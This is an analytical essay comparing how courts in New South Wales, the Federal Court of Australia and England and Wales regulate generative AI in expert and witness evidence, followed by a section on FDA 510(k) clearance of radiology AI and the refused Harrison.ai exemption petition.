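The court could have kept its ban and let lawyers apply for individual waivers. That might have led to an application in a large share of its civil cases, when the court had little time to spare. Bell (2026) told a dinner for lawyers, in *The year that was*, that bail applications rose from 2,235 in 2022 to 3,124 in 2024 and that judges often heard seven or more a day. Judges would also have added little, since the answers are in the supplier's contract and settings, which the lawyer can read as well as a judge. This is Shavell's point about leaving decisions to whoever knows more about the risk.

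The court's load is lighter, but it does not find out which platforms lawyers use or how carefully they check them. If a supplier breaks its promise, the judge may learn of it only after a leak. The revision also helps some litigants more than others. Bell has worried about "two tiers" of generative AI, with safer systems that only large firms can afford. A person using a free chatbot is much less likely to meet the conditions.

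### Other courts and an unfinished review

Six New South Wales bodies besides the Supreme Court have adopted the rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. They are the District Court, the Local Court, the Land and Environment Court, the Industrial Relations Commission, the Personal Injury Commission and the Civil and Administrative Tribunal.

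The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) adopt SC Gen 23, including any later amendments, so one revision by the Chief Justice changes the rule in all three courts. This saves the two lower courts from writing their own rules. But the Local Court hears much smaller cases, and an application for leave costs roughly the same whether the dispute is over $20,000 or $20 million.

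In *Use of Generative AI*, a notice of November 17, Bell (2025) opened a review of the practice note and gave the profession a month to comment. In a speech on February 5, 2026, he thanked lawyers for some very useful suggestions, but expected the practice note to remain "broadly unchanged" and thought an updated version was likely in March.

No new version appears to have followed. The UNSW list still described the note as under review on June 9. In September, *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by lawyers at the firm Clayton Utz, described the January 2025 rules as current. The news page of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which has entries up to September 2026, lists a reissued practice note for general civil cases but none on AI.

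### No applications

Bell reported in August 2025 that, according to the judges who manage the court's case lists, nobody had applied for leave to use generative AI in an expert report in the first seven months. No later application has come to light in published judgments or the Chief Justice's speeches. There may still have been some, because judges often settle procedural requests at short hearings without publishing reasons, and Bell's figure covered only the Supreme Court.

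Perhaps few experts wanted to use generative AI. Many already have ordinary software for statistics and accounts, which they can use without leave, and an expert who charges by the day has little reason to propose a tool that cuts three weeks' work to four days. If so, the rule has had almost no effect, good or bad.

The rule may instead have deterred people from applying. The administrative work alone seems too small to explain this. If an application cost the wholesaler $3,000 in legal fees and the model saved $30,000 of the accountant's time, applying would be worthwhile with anything above a 10% chance of success. But nobody knows the chance, because no judge has published a decision to go by. Each potential applicant therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay to find out what the court wants. Lawyers may also fear that the opposing side will use the application to cast doubt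 on the whole report.

Another possibility is that some experts used generative AI without asking. The court's guidelines tell judges to watch for undisclosed use, and list warning signs such as non-existent cases, repetitive language and spelling from other countries. These signs suit legal arguments, but using AI to search 6,000 invoices would leave none of these signs in the accountant's report. Bell describes an American case, *Kohls v Ellison*, in which a Stanford professor used the model GPT-4o to draft expert evidence about deepfakes. The evidence cited two articles that did not exist, and the other side asked the judge to exclude it. If the citations had been real, the use of AI might never have come up. The practice note requires ordinary witnesses to state that they did not use AI, but it doesn't require this of experts.

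There would be no applications on record if few experts wanted to use AI, if they were afraid to apply, or if they used it without asking, but each calls for a different response. If demand is low, the court could leave the rule alone. If experts are afraid to apply, it should loosen the rule or publish a test. If they are hiding their use, the rule burdens only the honest ones, and the court would do better to require a statement from every expert. Evidence from the Federal Court of Australia, which has required experts to disclose generative AI since April 2026, might help to tell these explanations apart. If experts who work in both courts often disclose it there, low demand cannot explain the lack of applications in New South Wales.

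### The experts' firms and the Chief Justice

Firms that supply expert witnesses have a commercial interest in a lighter rule, since it would make reports cheaper to produce. The advisory firm KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI* (2024), published within days of the first version, calls the requirements prescriptive but acknowledges that the court was trying to reduce well-publicised risks. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports* is more critical and describes the rules for experts as among the most conservative in the world. It compares guidance from seven places, including Singapore, Hong Kong and New Zealand, and finds that only New South Wales requires leave. But none of the other six documents is aimed specifically at experts, which weakens the comparison.

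The firm's best objection is that an application for leave may show the other side what the expert is looking for, because it has to describe the proposed use of AI and the documents. In the invented case, the finance manager would learn that the accountant suspects payments just under the second-signature limit, and could prepare an explanation months before seeing the report. The firm also objects to the cost of technology, procedures and manual checks, but most of that cost comes from using AI carefully and would remain if the court dropped the leave requirement.

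Alvarez & Marsal proposes that experts provide a certificate instead of seeking leave. The expert would declare that the information had stayed in a controlled environment, had been used only for that case and had not been used to train any model, the same conditions that lawyers already check for themselves. The expert would also confirm that someone had thoroughly checked the AI's output and that the opinions were independent. The firm sees a precedent in technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' choices to identify relevant documents. Courts came to accept it as safeguards and disclosure practices developed. The firm concedes that leave has advantages, since a report is easier to defend if the court has already approved the method.

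Bell does not appear to have answered these firms directly, but he has responded to the note's critics in general. In August 2025 he said he was "unapologetic" about being more cautious than any other Australian court. He described the note as nuanced, with only one absolute ban, and said that most of his original concerns remained, including invented sources, biased or outdated data, and the loss of confidentiality. He called the seven-month record interesting but did not see it as a reason to drop the leave requirement.

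Much of Bell's argument concerned the rule against checking AI with AI. In one Queensland case, a tribunal member who could not find a judgment cited by a litigant asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT described the facts and legal issues in detail, although the judgment did not exist. In another case, a lawyer researched submissions with Claude and checked them with Microsoft Copilot, but false citations still reached the court. These cases are good reasons to insist on human checking, but they are weaker support for the leave requirement, because both involved legal submissions, where the court allows AI without leave. Bell also said a colleague had asked GPT-4o what people thought of the Chief Justice as a judge and received a quotation from a newspaper article that did not exist. That model dates from 2024, so the story is poor evidence about the tools an expert would use now.

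By February 2026 Bell had an example closer to the work of expert witnesses. In a report for a federal government department, the consulting firm Deloitte had cited non-existent works and attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge. The report was not evidence in a lawsuit, but firms like Deloitte also write expert reports. A leave requirement might not have prevented the errors, because a judge who approves a tool in advance does not check the finished footnotes.

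*Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* (Neilson, 2025) also reported that Bell accepted that better technology might deal with some of his concerns. Better technology would not by itself answer his point about reasoning, and neither would the certificate, because an opponent cannot cross-examine an assurance that someone checked the output. The annexed record of prompts goes further, but the court could require that without an application. Requiring leave does let a judge reject a method before the client has paid for the report, and stop confidential documents from going into an unsafe program. Since January 2025, however, the court has trusted lawyers to check the program's safety themselves for subpoenaed material, without permission.

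## Courts that chose disclosure over permission

An expert in Sydney may need a judge's permission to use generative AI in one report and only a short statement in the next, because the Federal Court of Australia also sits there and does not require permission. Its Chief Justice, Debra Mortimer, issued the practice note GPN-AI on April 16, 2026. According to the court's *Notice to the Profession* (2026), the judges had spent much of 2024 and 2025 considering whether to issue guidance. The note covers everyone who appears in the court or files documents there, including witnesses, people without lawyers, and outsiders who produce documents under subpoena.

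### What the Federal Court asks people to disclose

People must disclose any use of generative AI to summarise or analyse information that a witness relies on, or to create images, video or sound for the court. They must also disclose any other use that could reasonably affect whether the court admits evidence or how the court assesses it. They must put the disclosure at the start of the document and describe, as concisely as possible, where and how they used AI.

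The forensic accountant's search of 6,000 invoices counts as analysis, so the accountant has to disclose it. Two sentences would probably be enough, for example saying that a language model picked out the 140 invoices discussed in section 4 and that the accountant then examined each of them. Experts don't have to annex their prompts, unlike experts with leave in New South Wales. But the Federal Court of Australia expects everyone to be able to tell a judge which AI they used, how and why, and a judge can demand disclosure in situations that the note does not list. A careful expert will therefore keep much the same record in both courts, but will have to produce it in the Federal Court only if asked.

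The requirement to disclose other uses of AI that might affect the evidence is an open standard that people have to apply to themselves. An affidavit in the Federal Court must reflect the witness's own recollection and knowledge, but the court does not ban the use of AI in drafting it. A witness who has a chatbot correct the grammar probably has nothing to disclose. If the chatbot changes "I think it was March" to "in March", that could matter a great deal, but a witness who hasn't noticed the change won't disclose it.

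Lawyers do not have to disclose AI in written arguments, but whoever is responsible for the document must have confirmed that the cases exist and support the argument, and that any chronology is accurate. The court leaves people to decide whether confidential material is safe in a particular program. It acknowledges that being certain may be "inconvenient or even quite difficult", and that the difficulty may influence whether people use AI at all. A rule can therefore discourage the use of AI even when nobody has to apply for permission.

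The court wants disclosures so that judges and opposing parties are not misled about how someone prepared the evidence, and so that it has information for its reviews of the practice note. GPN-AI has no standard form or central register, so someone will have to find and count the disclosures, each a few sentences long and filed with its own case. The court will also learn little about AI in legal arguments, where it does not normally require disclosure. Still, it would learn more from a handful of disclosures than the Supreme Court of New South Wales learned from seven months without an application. The Federal Court planned a symposium on the subject for later in the year.

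### England and Wales: from consultation to final report

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, set up a working group on AI in 2025 under Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge. The group included representatives of barristers and solicitors. Its original task was to consider whether lawyers needed new rules, and it asked to cover experts' use of AI as well.

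In February 2026 the group consulted on its first ideas in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. The paper cited a survey of 525 expert witnesses by Bond Solon, a company that trains them, in which 20% said they had used AI in that role. If experts in New South Wales behave in roughly the same way, low demand cannot fully explain why none of them applied for leave. But the survey covered only experts who chose to answer it, and some of them may have used AI only for tasks such as transcription, which need no leave.

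The group noted that a party could already ask a court to approve a use of AI, but thought an express rule on seeking permission might help, and asked whether it should be general or limited to certain uses. The final report came out at the end of October. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the group did not recommend making parties apply for permission.

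The group's reasoning about declarations in the February document suggests why. It thought AI was becoming so embedded in legal software that people would soon struggle to say when they had used it. A permission rule would make them answer that question before starting work. The group also feared that declarations would lead to more questions for judges and add to delays, and every application for permission puts a question to a judge. The group saw little sign of trouble where lawyers had used AI longest, in searching large collections of documents for material they must hand to the other side. English courts have accepted technology-assisted review since 2016. The group had heard that parties were cooperating over newer AI tools, and knew of no dispute that a judge had needed to settle.

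Most respondents to the consultation agreed that lawyers' existing professional duties were enough for legal arguments, but some American courts disagree. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. One magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also wants lawyers to name the program, identify the passages it generated, and certify that every citation is accurate. The English group decided that a lawyer who puts their name to a document has already taken responsibility for it. It also worried that naming the program might seem to shift some of that responsibility to the software.

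#### Witnesses of fact

Respondents to the consultation disagreed most about witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did. Some feared that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" without anyone noticing, according to the Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The working group replied that many of these worries were older than AI, and considered whether cross-examination and the signed statement of truth might already be enough to address them.

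It decided that they were not. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported that witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Lawyers who sign statements in a case would be exempt unless they were themselves giving evidence about the facts. The February proposal would have required the lawyer to make the declaration and ruled out even rephrasing. The final version puts the duty on the witness and covers only AI use that affects the substance, so a witness could use any program that left the content unchanged.

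This disclosure rule works more like a ban, because a witness whose statement AI influenced cannot truthfully sign the declaration and has to rewrite the statement or explain the problem to the court. England's rule on this point would be close to that of New South Wales, which requires a similar statement in every affidavit.

#### Experts

In February the group proposed that experts explain every use of AI except administrative ones such as transcription, and name the tools. The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes a narrower rule in the final report, under which experts would declare AI that had generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the group's deputy chair, told a conference of experts that the declaration might cover the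 method used and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose. She expected it to name the tool only in exceptional cases.

The accountant would probably have to declare the invoice search, because any invoice the model passed over would never reach the report. An expert could argue otherwise, since the group itself remarked in February that it was hard to see why extracting material from a large set of documents should always need disclosure. The recommendations also have no force until the committee that writes the civil procedure rules adopts them.

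Smith told experts not to wait for the new rules, and to tell the lawyers who instruct them about any AI they plan to use. They had a recent reason to do so in *Cornwall Council v M*, a family court case described in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). An independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot to help write a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the reports much weight. A judge who reviewed the plan might have limited Copilot's role before anyone paid for the reports, but in England, as in the Federal Court of Australia, a conversation between the expert and the lawyer could have done the same.

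### Who misuses AI in court

The people who most often get into trouble with AI in Australian courts are not experts. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) is based on 520 cases from ten countries, dated January 2023 to September 2025. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) researchers searched court websites and commercial legal databases for official records in which a court or tribunal noted that someone had used, or probably used, generative AI to prepare material for a case. They left out anything known only from news reports or hearsay.

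| Who used AI in the 87 Australian cases | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 68 | 78% |
| Lawyers | 10 | 11% |
| Others, including experts and third parties | 9 | 10% |

Typical problems include citations to cases that do not exist, weak legal reasoning, defective forms, and large numbers of incoherent documents. A rule requiring experts to get the court's permission to use AI would have applied to at most nine of the 87 cases, and probably fewer, since some of the nine involved people who were not experts.

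The researchers call the dataset the "tip of the iceberg", and it is a poor guide to how often each group misuses AI. American cases make up 319 of the 520, partly because the public can read documents filed in US federal courts, while in Australia many filings stay private and many decisions go unpublished. Some misuse is also much easier to spot. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case does not exist, but an expert's faulty AI analysis may look like any other analysis. Experts could therefore account for a larger share of actual misuse than of the known cases.

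Disclosure rules do not cover most of the 68 self-represented litigants either. Invented cases usually appear in legal arguments, where the Federal Court requires checking but not disclosure. The English working group could not make proposals for people without lawyers because they were outside its remit, but it asked others to take up the question urgently. In February it had said that a declaration might at least warn the court that material could be inaccurate or invented, but that people might ignore the requirement. It reached no conclusion, and it did not want to discourage people who may have no other source of legal help.

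Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chaired the Civil Justice Council at the time, is more relaxed than Chief Justice Bell about such litigants. In a lecture at Bell's court, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he said that almost every litigant now consults a language model before seeing a lawyer. He reported that colleagues had found many of the resulting documents better than what people without lawyers used to file. These are judges' impressions, not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a declaration of AI use from such litigants would be nearly worthless as a warning, because it would not help a judge choose which documents to check. It would be more useful for a judge to know whether a person had looked up each case.

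### Asking only when there is a reason

The Supreme Court of Victoria's practice note of May 2026 relies more on the judge. People may prepare documents with AI if they follow the note, and the court may ask them about it. This creates very little administrative work because most people never have to explain their use of AI. But a judge has to suspect something before asking, so the court learns mainly about uses that went visibly wrong.

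Rules that people apply to themselves also depend on people knowing about them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which reported on AI in the state's courts in October 2025, found that fewer than a third of surveyed lawyers had read the court's earlier guidelines. A leave requirement would have had the same problem, since a lawyer who does not know about it will not apply. The Supreme Court of New South Wales partly solves this by requiring lawyers to tell experts about its rules when hiring them, and a court with a disclosure rule could do the same.

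### What checking afterwards costs

Under a disclosure rule, testing a method starts when the evidence arrives, and much of the work falls on the opposing party. In September 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ruled in a dispute over AI summaries of more than 7,500 documents. If comparing one summary with its original takes five minutes, checking 7,500 takes 625 hours, or almost 16 weeks of full-time work. That may be more work than having people summarize the documents that matter.

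Checking a sample is much faster. Comparing 300 randomly chosen summaries with the originals would take about 25 hours. If all 300 were accurate, the checker could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set were wrong. That might be good enough for sorting documents, but 1% of 7,500 is 75 summaries, and one of them could be of the email that decides the case. A party that plans to rely on particular documents still has to read them.

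Permission has an advantage here. At an early hearing, a judge could settle the sample size and the acceptable error rate before either side spends the money. If the parties first argue about these after one of them has summarised everything, the summaries may be wasted. But this benefit does not require a general rule that parties seek permission. Parties who expect to process thousands of documents can raise the method with the judge or each other, as the English group found they were already doing for document searches. The accountant with a small set of invoices only has to disclose the use of AI.

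### False and missing declarations

The main weakness of disclosure is that courts cannot easily detect people who lie about using AI or don't mention it. An expert who has seen a judge discount a report written with Copilot has a motive to hide its use in the next one. AI may also affect other witnesses' statements in ways the witnesses do not recognise.

Courts that learn of AI use often do so by means other than disclosure. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) describes a rape trial in Lewes, in southern England, in which the only prosecution witness had a phone containing AI-written practice questions and suggested answers for cross-examination. The trial judge treated this as coaching and halted the prosecution. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, reasoning that coaching normally happens in private, whereas here the jury could see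 everything the AI had produced and compare it with the witness's answers. The saved documents made a fair trial possible even though nobody had disclosed them in advance. If the witness had deleted them, the defence might never have known about them.

The usual reply to this objection is that a permission rule has the same weakness, because anyone willing to hide AI use from the court can also fail to apply. Suppose that 20 of every 100 experts use AI, the share in the Bond Solon survey, and that five of the 20 would hide it under either rule. A permission rule would then produce 15 applications and a disclosure rule 15 disclosures, and both would miss the same five experts. If an application costs $3,000 and a disclosure $100, the permission rule costs $43,500 more. The extra cost is justified only if judges prevent enough harm from AI use by the 15 honest experts, who are probably more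 careful than the other five.

However, the two rules may not lead the same number of people to conceal their use of AI. Requiring permission gives people more reasons to hide it, since an application takes time and may fail or alert the other side. Disclosure comes after the work is finished, so an expert who fears losing credibility is tempted to hide AI use when the report is already written and paid for. Nobody has measured which temptation is stronger.

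A breach is easier to prove under a permission rule. An expert who used AI to write a report in New South Wales without leave has clearly broken the rule, whatever the AI contributed. An expert in the Federal Court who did not disclose drafting help can say that it did not seem likely to affect the evidence, and the court then has to decide whether to accept that. Requiring every expert to state whether they used generative AI would remove most of that excuse, but it would also add a line to the reports of the many experts who did not use it.

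## Radiology AI in the United States: clearance device by device and the refused exemption

When the FDA clears a piece of radiology software, any number of hospitals may use it on their patients' scans without asking again, whereas a judge who rules on an expert's use of AI decides about one report. The usual route to the American market is a 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Although its official name is "premarket notification", it is a permission regime, because a company may not sell the device until the FDA agrees. Software that looks for disease in scans generally needs clearance, though some medical software and some clinical trials do not.

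### How a 510(k) works

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, as the FDA summarised in a Federal Register notice (2025). Class I devices need only meet general duties such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as particular performance tests. Class III covers higher-risk devices for which neither set of duties gives enough assurance of safety and effectiveness, so the maker has to prove both from scratch. Most radiology AI is in class II.

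The maker of a class II device starts by choosing a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. It compares the purpose and technology of the two devices and tests whether any differences matter. If FDA reviewers find gaps in the file, they can put it on hold until the maker fills them. The FDA clears the new device if reviewers find it "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, which roughly means that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

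### One file: K253818

On November 28, 2025, the FDA received a submission from the Australian company Harrison.ai for its software Annalise Enterprise, and cleared it 95 days later, on March 3, 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. The software examines CT scans of the brain for an acute infarct, tissue that has recently died because a stroke cut off its blood supply. When it finds signs of one, it sends an alert and moves the scan up the radiologist's queue. It never moves a scan down, and doctors may not rely on it to rule out a stroke.

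The FDA (2026) published its clearance letter with a 21-page summary of the file. Harrison.ai chose as its predicate Rapid NCCT Stroke, a program that looks for bleeding and blocked large arteries on the same kind of scan. Harrison.ai compared its software with that program's artery function on ten characteristics and reported differences in two, the target finding and the AI's performance.

The company had trained its model on more than 200,000 brain scans. It tested the model on new scans from five American hospital sites, 977 with thin slices and 1,050 with thicker ones. Two specialist doctors decided which scans showed an infarct, using more advanced imaging when it was available, and a third settled disagreements.

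| | Annalise Enterprise | Rapid NCCT Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Infarcts in most parts of the brain | Blocked large arteries |
| Affected scans that it flags (sensitivity) | 78.1% to 89.2% | 63.5% |
| Unaffected scans that it leaves alone (specificity) | 83.2% to 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Average time to an alert | 82 seconds | 150 seconds |

The ranges come from ten settings, some of which catch more strokes while others raise fewer false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 scans showed an infarct, the software at a middle setting would flag 43 of the 50, miss seven, and also flag about 82 scans with no infarct. About two in three alerts would be false. That may be acceptable for software that only reorders a queue, because a false alert means a radiologist reads one scan early and other patients wait a little longer.

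"Substantially equivalent" evidently leaves room for judgment, since the two programs look for different things. Harrison.ai argued that the predicate cannot flag about 70% of patients with this type of stroke. The summary contains no evidence about patients' health. Harrison.ai compared its 82 seconds with a published figure of about 59 minutes before anyone opens a stroke scan, and concluded that the software could save an hour. It did not test whether any hospital treated patients sooner.

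### Numbers, waiting times and fees

The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, the most in its history, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. At least 255 were radiology devices cleared through 510(k), as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The totals are approximate because the FDA compiles its list partly by searching public summaries for AI-related words and sometimes adds older devices.

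Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of FDA records, counts 81 authorisations in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second, about the same pace as in 2025. It also gives the time from filing to decision in the second quarter. The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026.

| Route | Used for | Median days | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
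|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional 510(k) | A new device or a substantial change | 170.5 | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Special 510(k) | Some changes to the maker's own device | 29 | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | A new type of device with no predicate | 328 and 485 (two cases) | $191,020 | $47,755 |

The two De Novo decisions covered software that classifies brain-scan patterns associated with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, and a system that assesses burns. Makers of similar products can now use these two products as predicates and take the shorter route.

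If hospitals run a program on 200,000 scans, the fee comes to 14 cents a scan. The tests cost more, and their cost does not fall when a product has few users. Finding enough test cases of a disease that appears in one scan in 10,000 requires a huge collection of scans, and hospitals may pay little for software that detects it. Reviewing each device therefore discourages software for rare findings most, even if the reviewers never refuse a device.

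AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of all 1,430 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2025, of which 1,376 were cleared through 510(k). Of the 740 companies involved, 502 had only one authorised device, so the cost of learning how the FDA works fell on a single product.

### The petition

In October 2025 the consulting firm Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k): programs that detect possible disease, programs that assess a suspicious area, programs that do both, and triage programs like the one in K253818. Under the proposal, a company that had obtained one clearance in the ordinary way could sell further devices without review. A triage clearance would count only towards more triage software, but a clearance for any of the other three types would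 cover all three.

Under the petition, a company with clearance for software that detects lung nodules on chest X-rays could start selling, without any official examining it first, a program that estimates whether a breast lesion is cancerous. After the first clearance, the FDA would in effect be approving the company instead of its products.

The exemption would have required companies to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, put the instructions inside the software, and sell only to sites that train their users. The existing special controls would still have applied, and a company could still have chosen to file a 510(k).

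If the FDA does not respond to such a petition within 180 days, the exemption takes effect by law. The FDA replied after about 160 days, but an overloaded office could have lost its power to review these devices by missing that deadline.

The exemption would have covered only part of the FDA's work. At least 10 of the 86 AI devices the agency authorised in the second quarter of 2026 fell under the six product codes listed in the petition. Many other radiology programs that process or measure images fall under different codes.

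### Do American hospitals get narrower software?

Harrison.ai's main argument was that makers sell Americans cut-down versions of their products. Its evidence included a slide, reproduced in Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, that the physician Keith Dreyer had shown to an FDA advisory committee in 2024. The slide compares the findings that AI can report in the United States with the larger number available in Britain, the EU and Asia. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the FDA's decision, the company wrote that systems abroad can check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. The company's own nine American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans.

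At that rate, 100 findings would take about 69 files and $2 million in fees, not counting the cost of testing. A company might need fewer files because it can put several findings in one, but each finding still needs its own test cases.

Innolitics (2026) analysed 20 of the public comments and found that three other makers, AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim, also described their American products as much narrower than their European ones. These companies would all gain from lighter rules, but they are well placed to know what they sell in each market, and a buyer could check their claims.

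It is harder to show that the difference harms patients. A list of 100 findings may include many that the software detects badly or that would not change anyone's treatment. European regulators may also have allowed functions that American reviewers would have been right to reject. The comparison shows that the two regulatory systems lead to different products, but judging which system is closer to right would require a separate test of the extra functions.

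Harrison.ai also pointed out that the FDA tracks withdrawn and rejected applications but does not systematically track products that makers shrink in response to its feedback. If a company removes 90 findings from a product and wins clearance for the rest, the FDA records a success. The FDA could measure this chilling effect on applicants by asking each one what it had dropped and why.

### The comments

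Harrison.ai counted 48 comments, most of which opposed the petition, according to Carey. Innolitics classified 20 comments: six in favour, eight in favour with conditions and six against.

According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, Lunit, which makes cancer-detection software, said that repeating a 510(k) for each minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety and a lot of cost. Quibim supported the petition with added safeguards and argued that radiologists look for many problems at once, while the American system produces tools that each look for one. Lunit's complaint about updates is weaker than its complaint about new lesions, because in April 2026 the FDA cleared changes to its mammography software through a Special 510(k), a route that usually takes about a month.

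RevealDx, another maker, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely, although it had won a clearance of its own in February and might have benefited. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging also opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA 2026) argued that a model that works on mammograms may fail on lung nodules, because the patients, the images and the physics behind them all differ. It also warned that AI can miss a disease without anyone noticing, whereas a broken machine would be obvious.

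The most detailed comment came from the American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 doctors and physicists. It set out ten changes for the FDA to make if it granted the exemption, but did not ask the agency to refuse. Its members expected most companies to act in good faith but feared that an exemption would let some make "strategically flexible interpretations".

The college described two ways to game the exemption. A company could seek clearance for a simple program only to unlock the exemption, then use the exemption for a more complex one. Or it could put a product under the wrong code, because makers of exempt devices would choose their own codes, which the FDA now assigns during review. This resembles the problem of providers classifying their own systems under the EU's AI Act. The college suggested that officials check each code and that exemptions stay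 within the same kind of imaging, so that clearance for a flat chest X-ray would not cover a three-dimensional CT scan. These changes would prevent much of the gaming, but each would bring back some of the review that the petition aimed to remove.

The college also worried about who would check the software instead. Large hospitals can test it on their own patients, but small practices mostly have to trust the manufacturer, and nobody pays either of them for the work. An exemption can therefore reduce work for manufacturers and the FDA while adding work for thousands of clinics, and official figures would not include that added work.

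### The refusal of April 1, 2026

The FDA refused the petition in a 16-page letter. Carey reported that the first of several reasons was that clearance of one device is little evidence about the next. Reviewers judge a particular device against a particular predicate. They do not certify that the company's methods are good in general or that it will use them again, and Harrison.ai had offered no evidence that it would.

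The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, its reviewers had put on hold every 510(k) submitted under one of the product codes for detection and diagnosis software. The reasons always included problems with the company's performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure. If even experienced companies always fall short, it argued, the FDA should look again at what it demands. The figure alone supports neither conclusion. The holds support the FDA's position if they exposed software that performed badly. But if the companies later won clearance with the same software and better paperwork, applicants cannot predict the FDA's standard, just as the experts in New South Wales do not know what a judge wants. The FDA could settle this by publishing how the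 software changed between the hold and the decision.

The agency also argued that skills do not transfer well between products, because each new use needs people who understand that part of medicine, a suitable collection of scans and a sound way to decide which patients have the disease. For the same reason, it rejected the idea that detection and diagnosis software are interchangeable. Testing whether a program finds a lesion differs from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion that a doctor has already marked.

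The FDA also applied its usual criteria for exemptions. One is that users could readily notice a change that makes the device less safe before it causes harm, or that such a change would not materially add to the risk. Harrison.ai had said that radiologists could notice such changes by looking at the images. The FDA replied that a doctor often cannot know at the time whether the software is right. A biopsy may be the only way to check a suspicious mammogram, so the patient may have to undergo the procedure before the software's mistake is discovered.

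The FDA's last objection was that companies would have assessed their own devices' risks and decided what monitoring was proportionate, while the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate the individual plans. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) adds that the agency cited the general limits of monitoring devices after sale.

The FDA's reasons for refusing the exemption are strong against the version Harrison.ai wrote, especially its extension from one type of software to another, but weaker against a narrower version. A company with five cleared chest X-ray programs that wants to add a sixth has shown much more than a company with one, and the FDA's argument about a single clearance does not address that case.

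### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a maker describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test each one, and what result would be good enough. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any change that stays within the plan without filing again.

Harrison.ai could have written a predetermined change control plan for its stroke software. The plan might allow the company to retrain the model on scans from new machines and release the new version the same day if it caught at least 85% of infarcts in 1,000 fresh scans. Otherwise, the company would have to keep the old version or file a new 510(k). But K253818 contained no plan, and neither did a Special 510(k) that the FDA cleared for the same product line in 35 days in 2025, according to the 510k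 Database's *K250831 Annalise Enterprise*.

Few companies use these plans. Innolitics found them in 12 of the 86 authorisations (14%) in the second quarter of 2026. Eleven of the 12 were Traditional 510(k)s, so the companies had gone through the full process, and the twelfth relied on a plan that the FDA had already cleared. RSNA wants the FDA to make the plans compulsory, with a way for hospitals to report problems directly to the agency.

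The plans address only part of the petition. They make it easier to improve a device the FDA has already cleared, and may make the device safer, because a company that cannot easily update its software may leave a known fault in place. But changes generally have to stay within the device's original purpose. If Harrison.ai wanted its stroke software to detect brain tumours as well, it would almost certainly need another 510(k). The petition was mainly about new findings, and the company says the plans do not solve the problem.

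Harrison.ai's remaining complaint is about the slow, expensive studies that companies run for many detection and diagnosis programs, in which several doctors each read the same scans with and without the software. It would rather test the software alone against known diagnoses, as it did in K253818 for software that only reorders a queue. The American College of Radiology was open to this if only doctors who can read the scans unaided may use the software. This seems more promising than the exemption because it would make each review cheaper while still letting the FDA see the results before sale. The risk is that doctors may trust a program too much, and testing the software alone cannot reveal this.

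### What reviewers see before sale, and what hospitals see afterwards

A premarket file includes a count of the cases that the software missed, which complaints rarely provide. Harrison.ai's testers knew which scans showed an infarct, so they could calculate that a given setting missed 14% of them. In a hospital, no alert tells staff that the software has missed a stroke. The radiologist finds it later in the queue and writes the report, usually without filing a complaint.

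The FDA's database of device problems, known as MAUDE, relies on people to report them. The American College of Radiology considers it inadequate for radiology AI, because a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about one scan seldom files a report. A rise in the miss rate from 14% to 24% might therefore go unreported.

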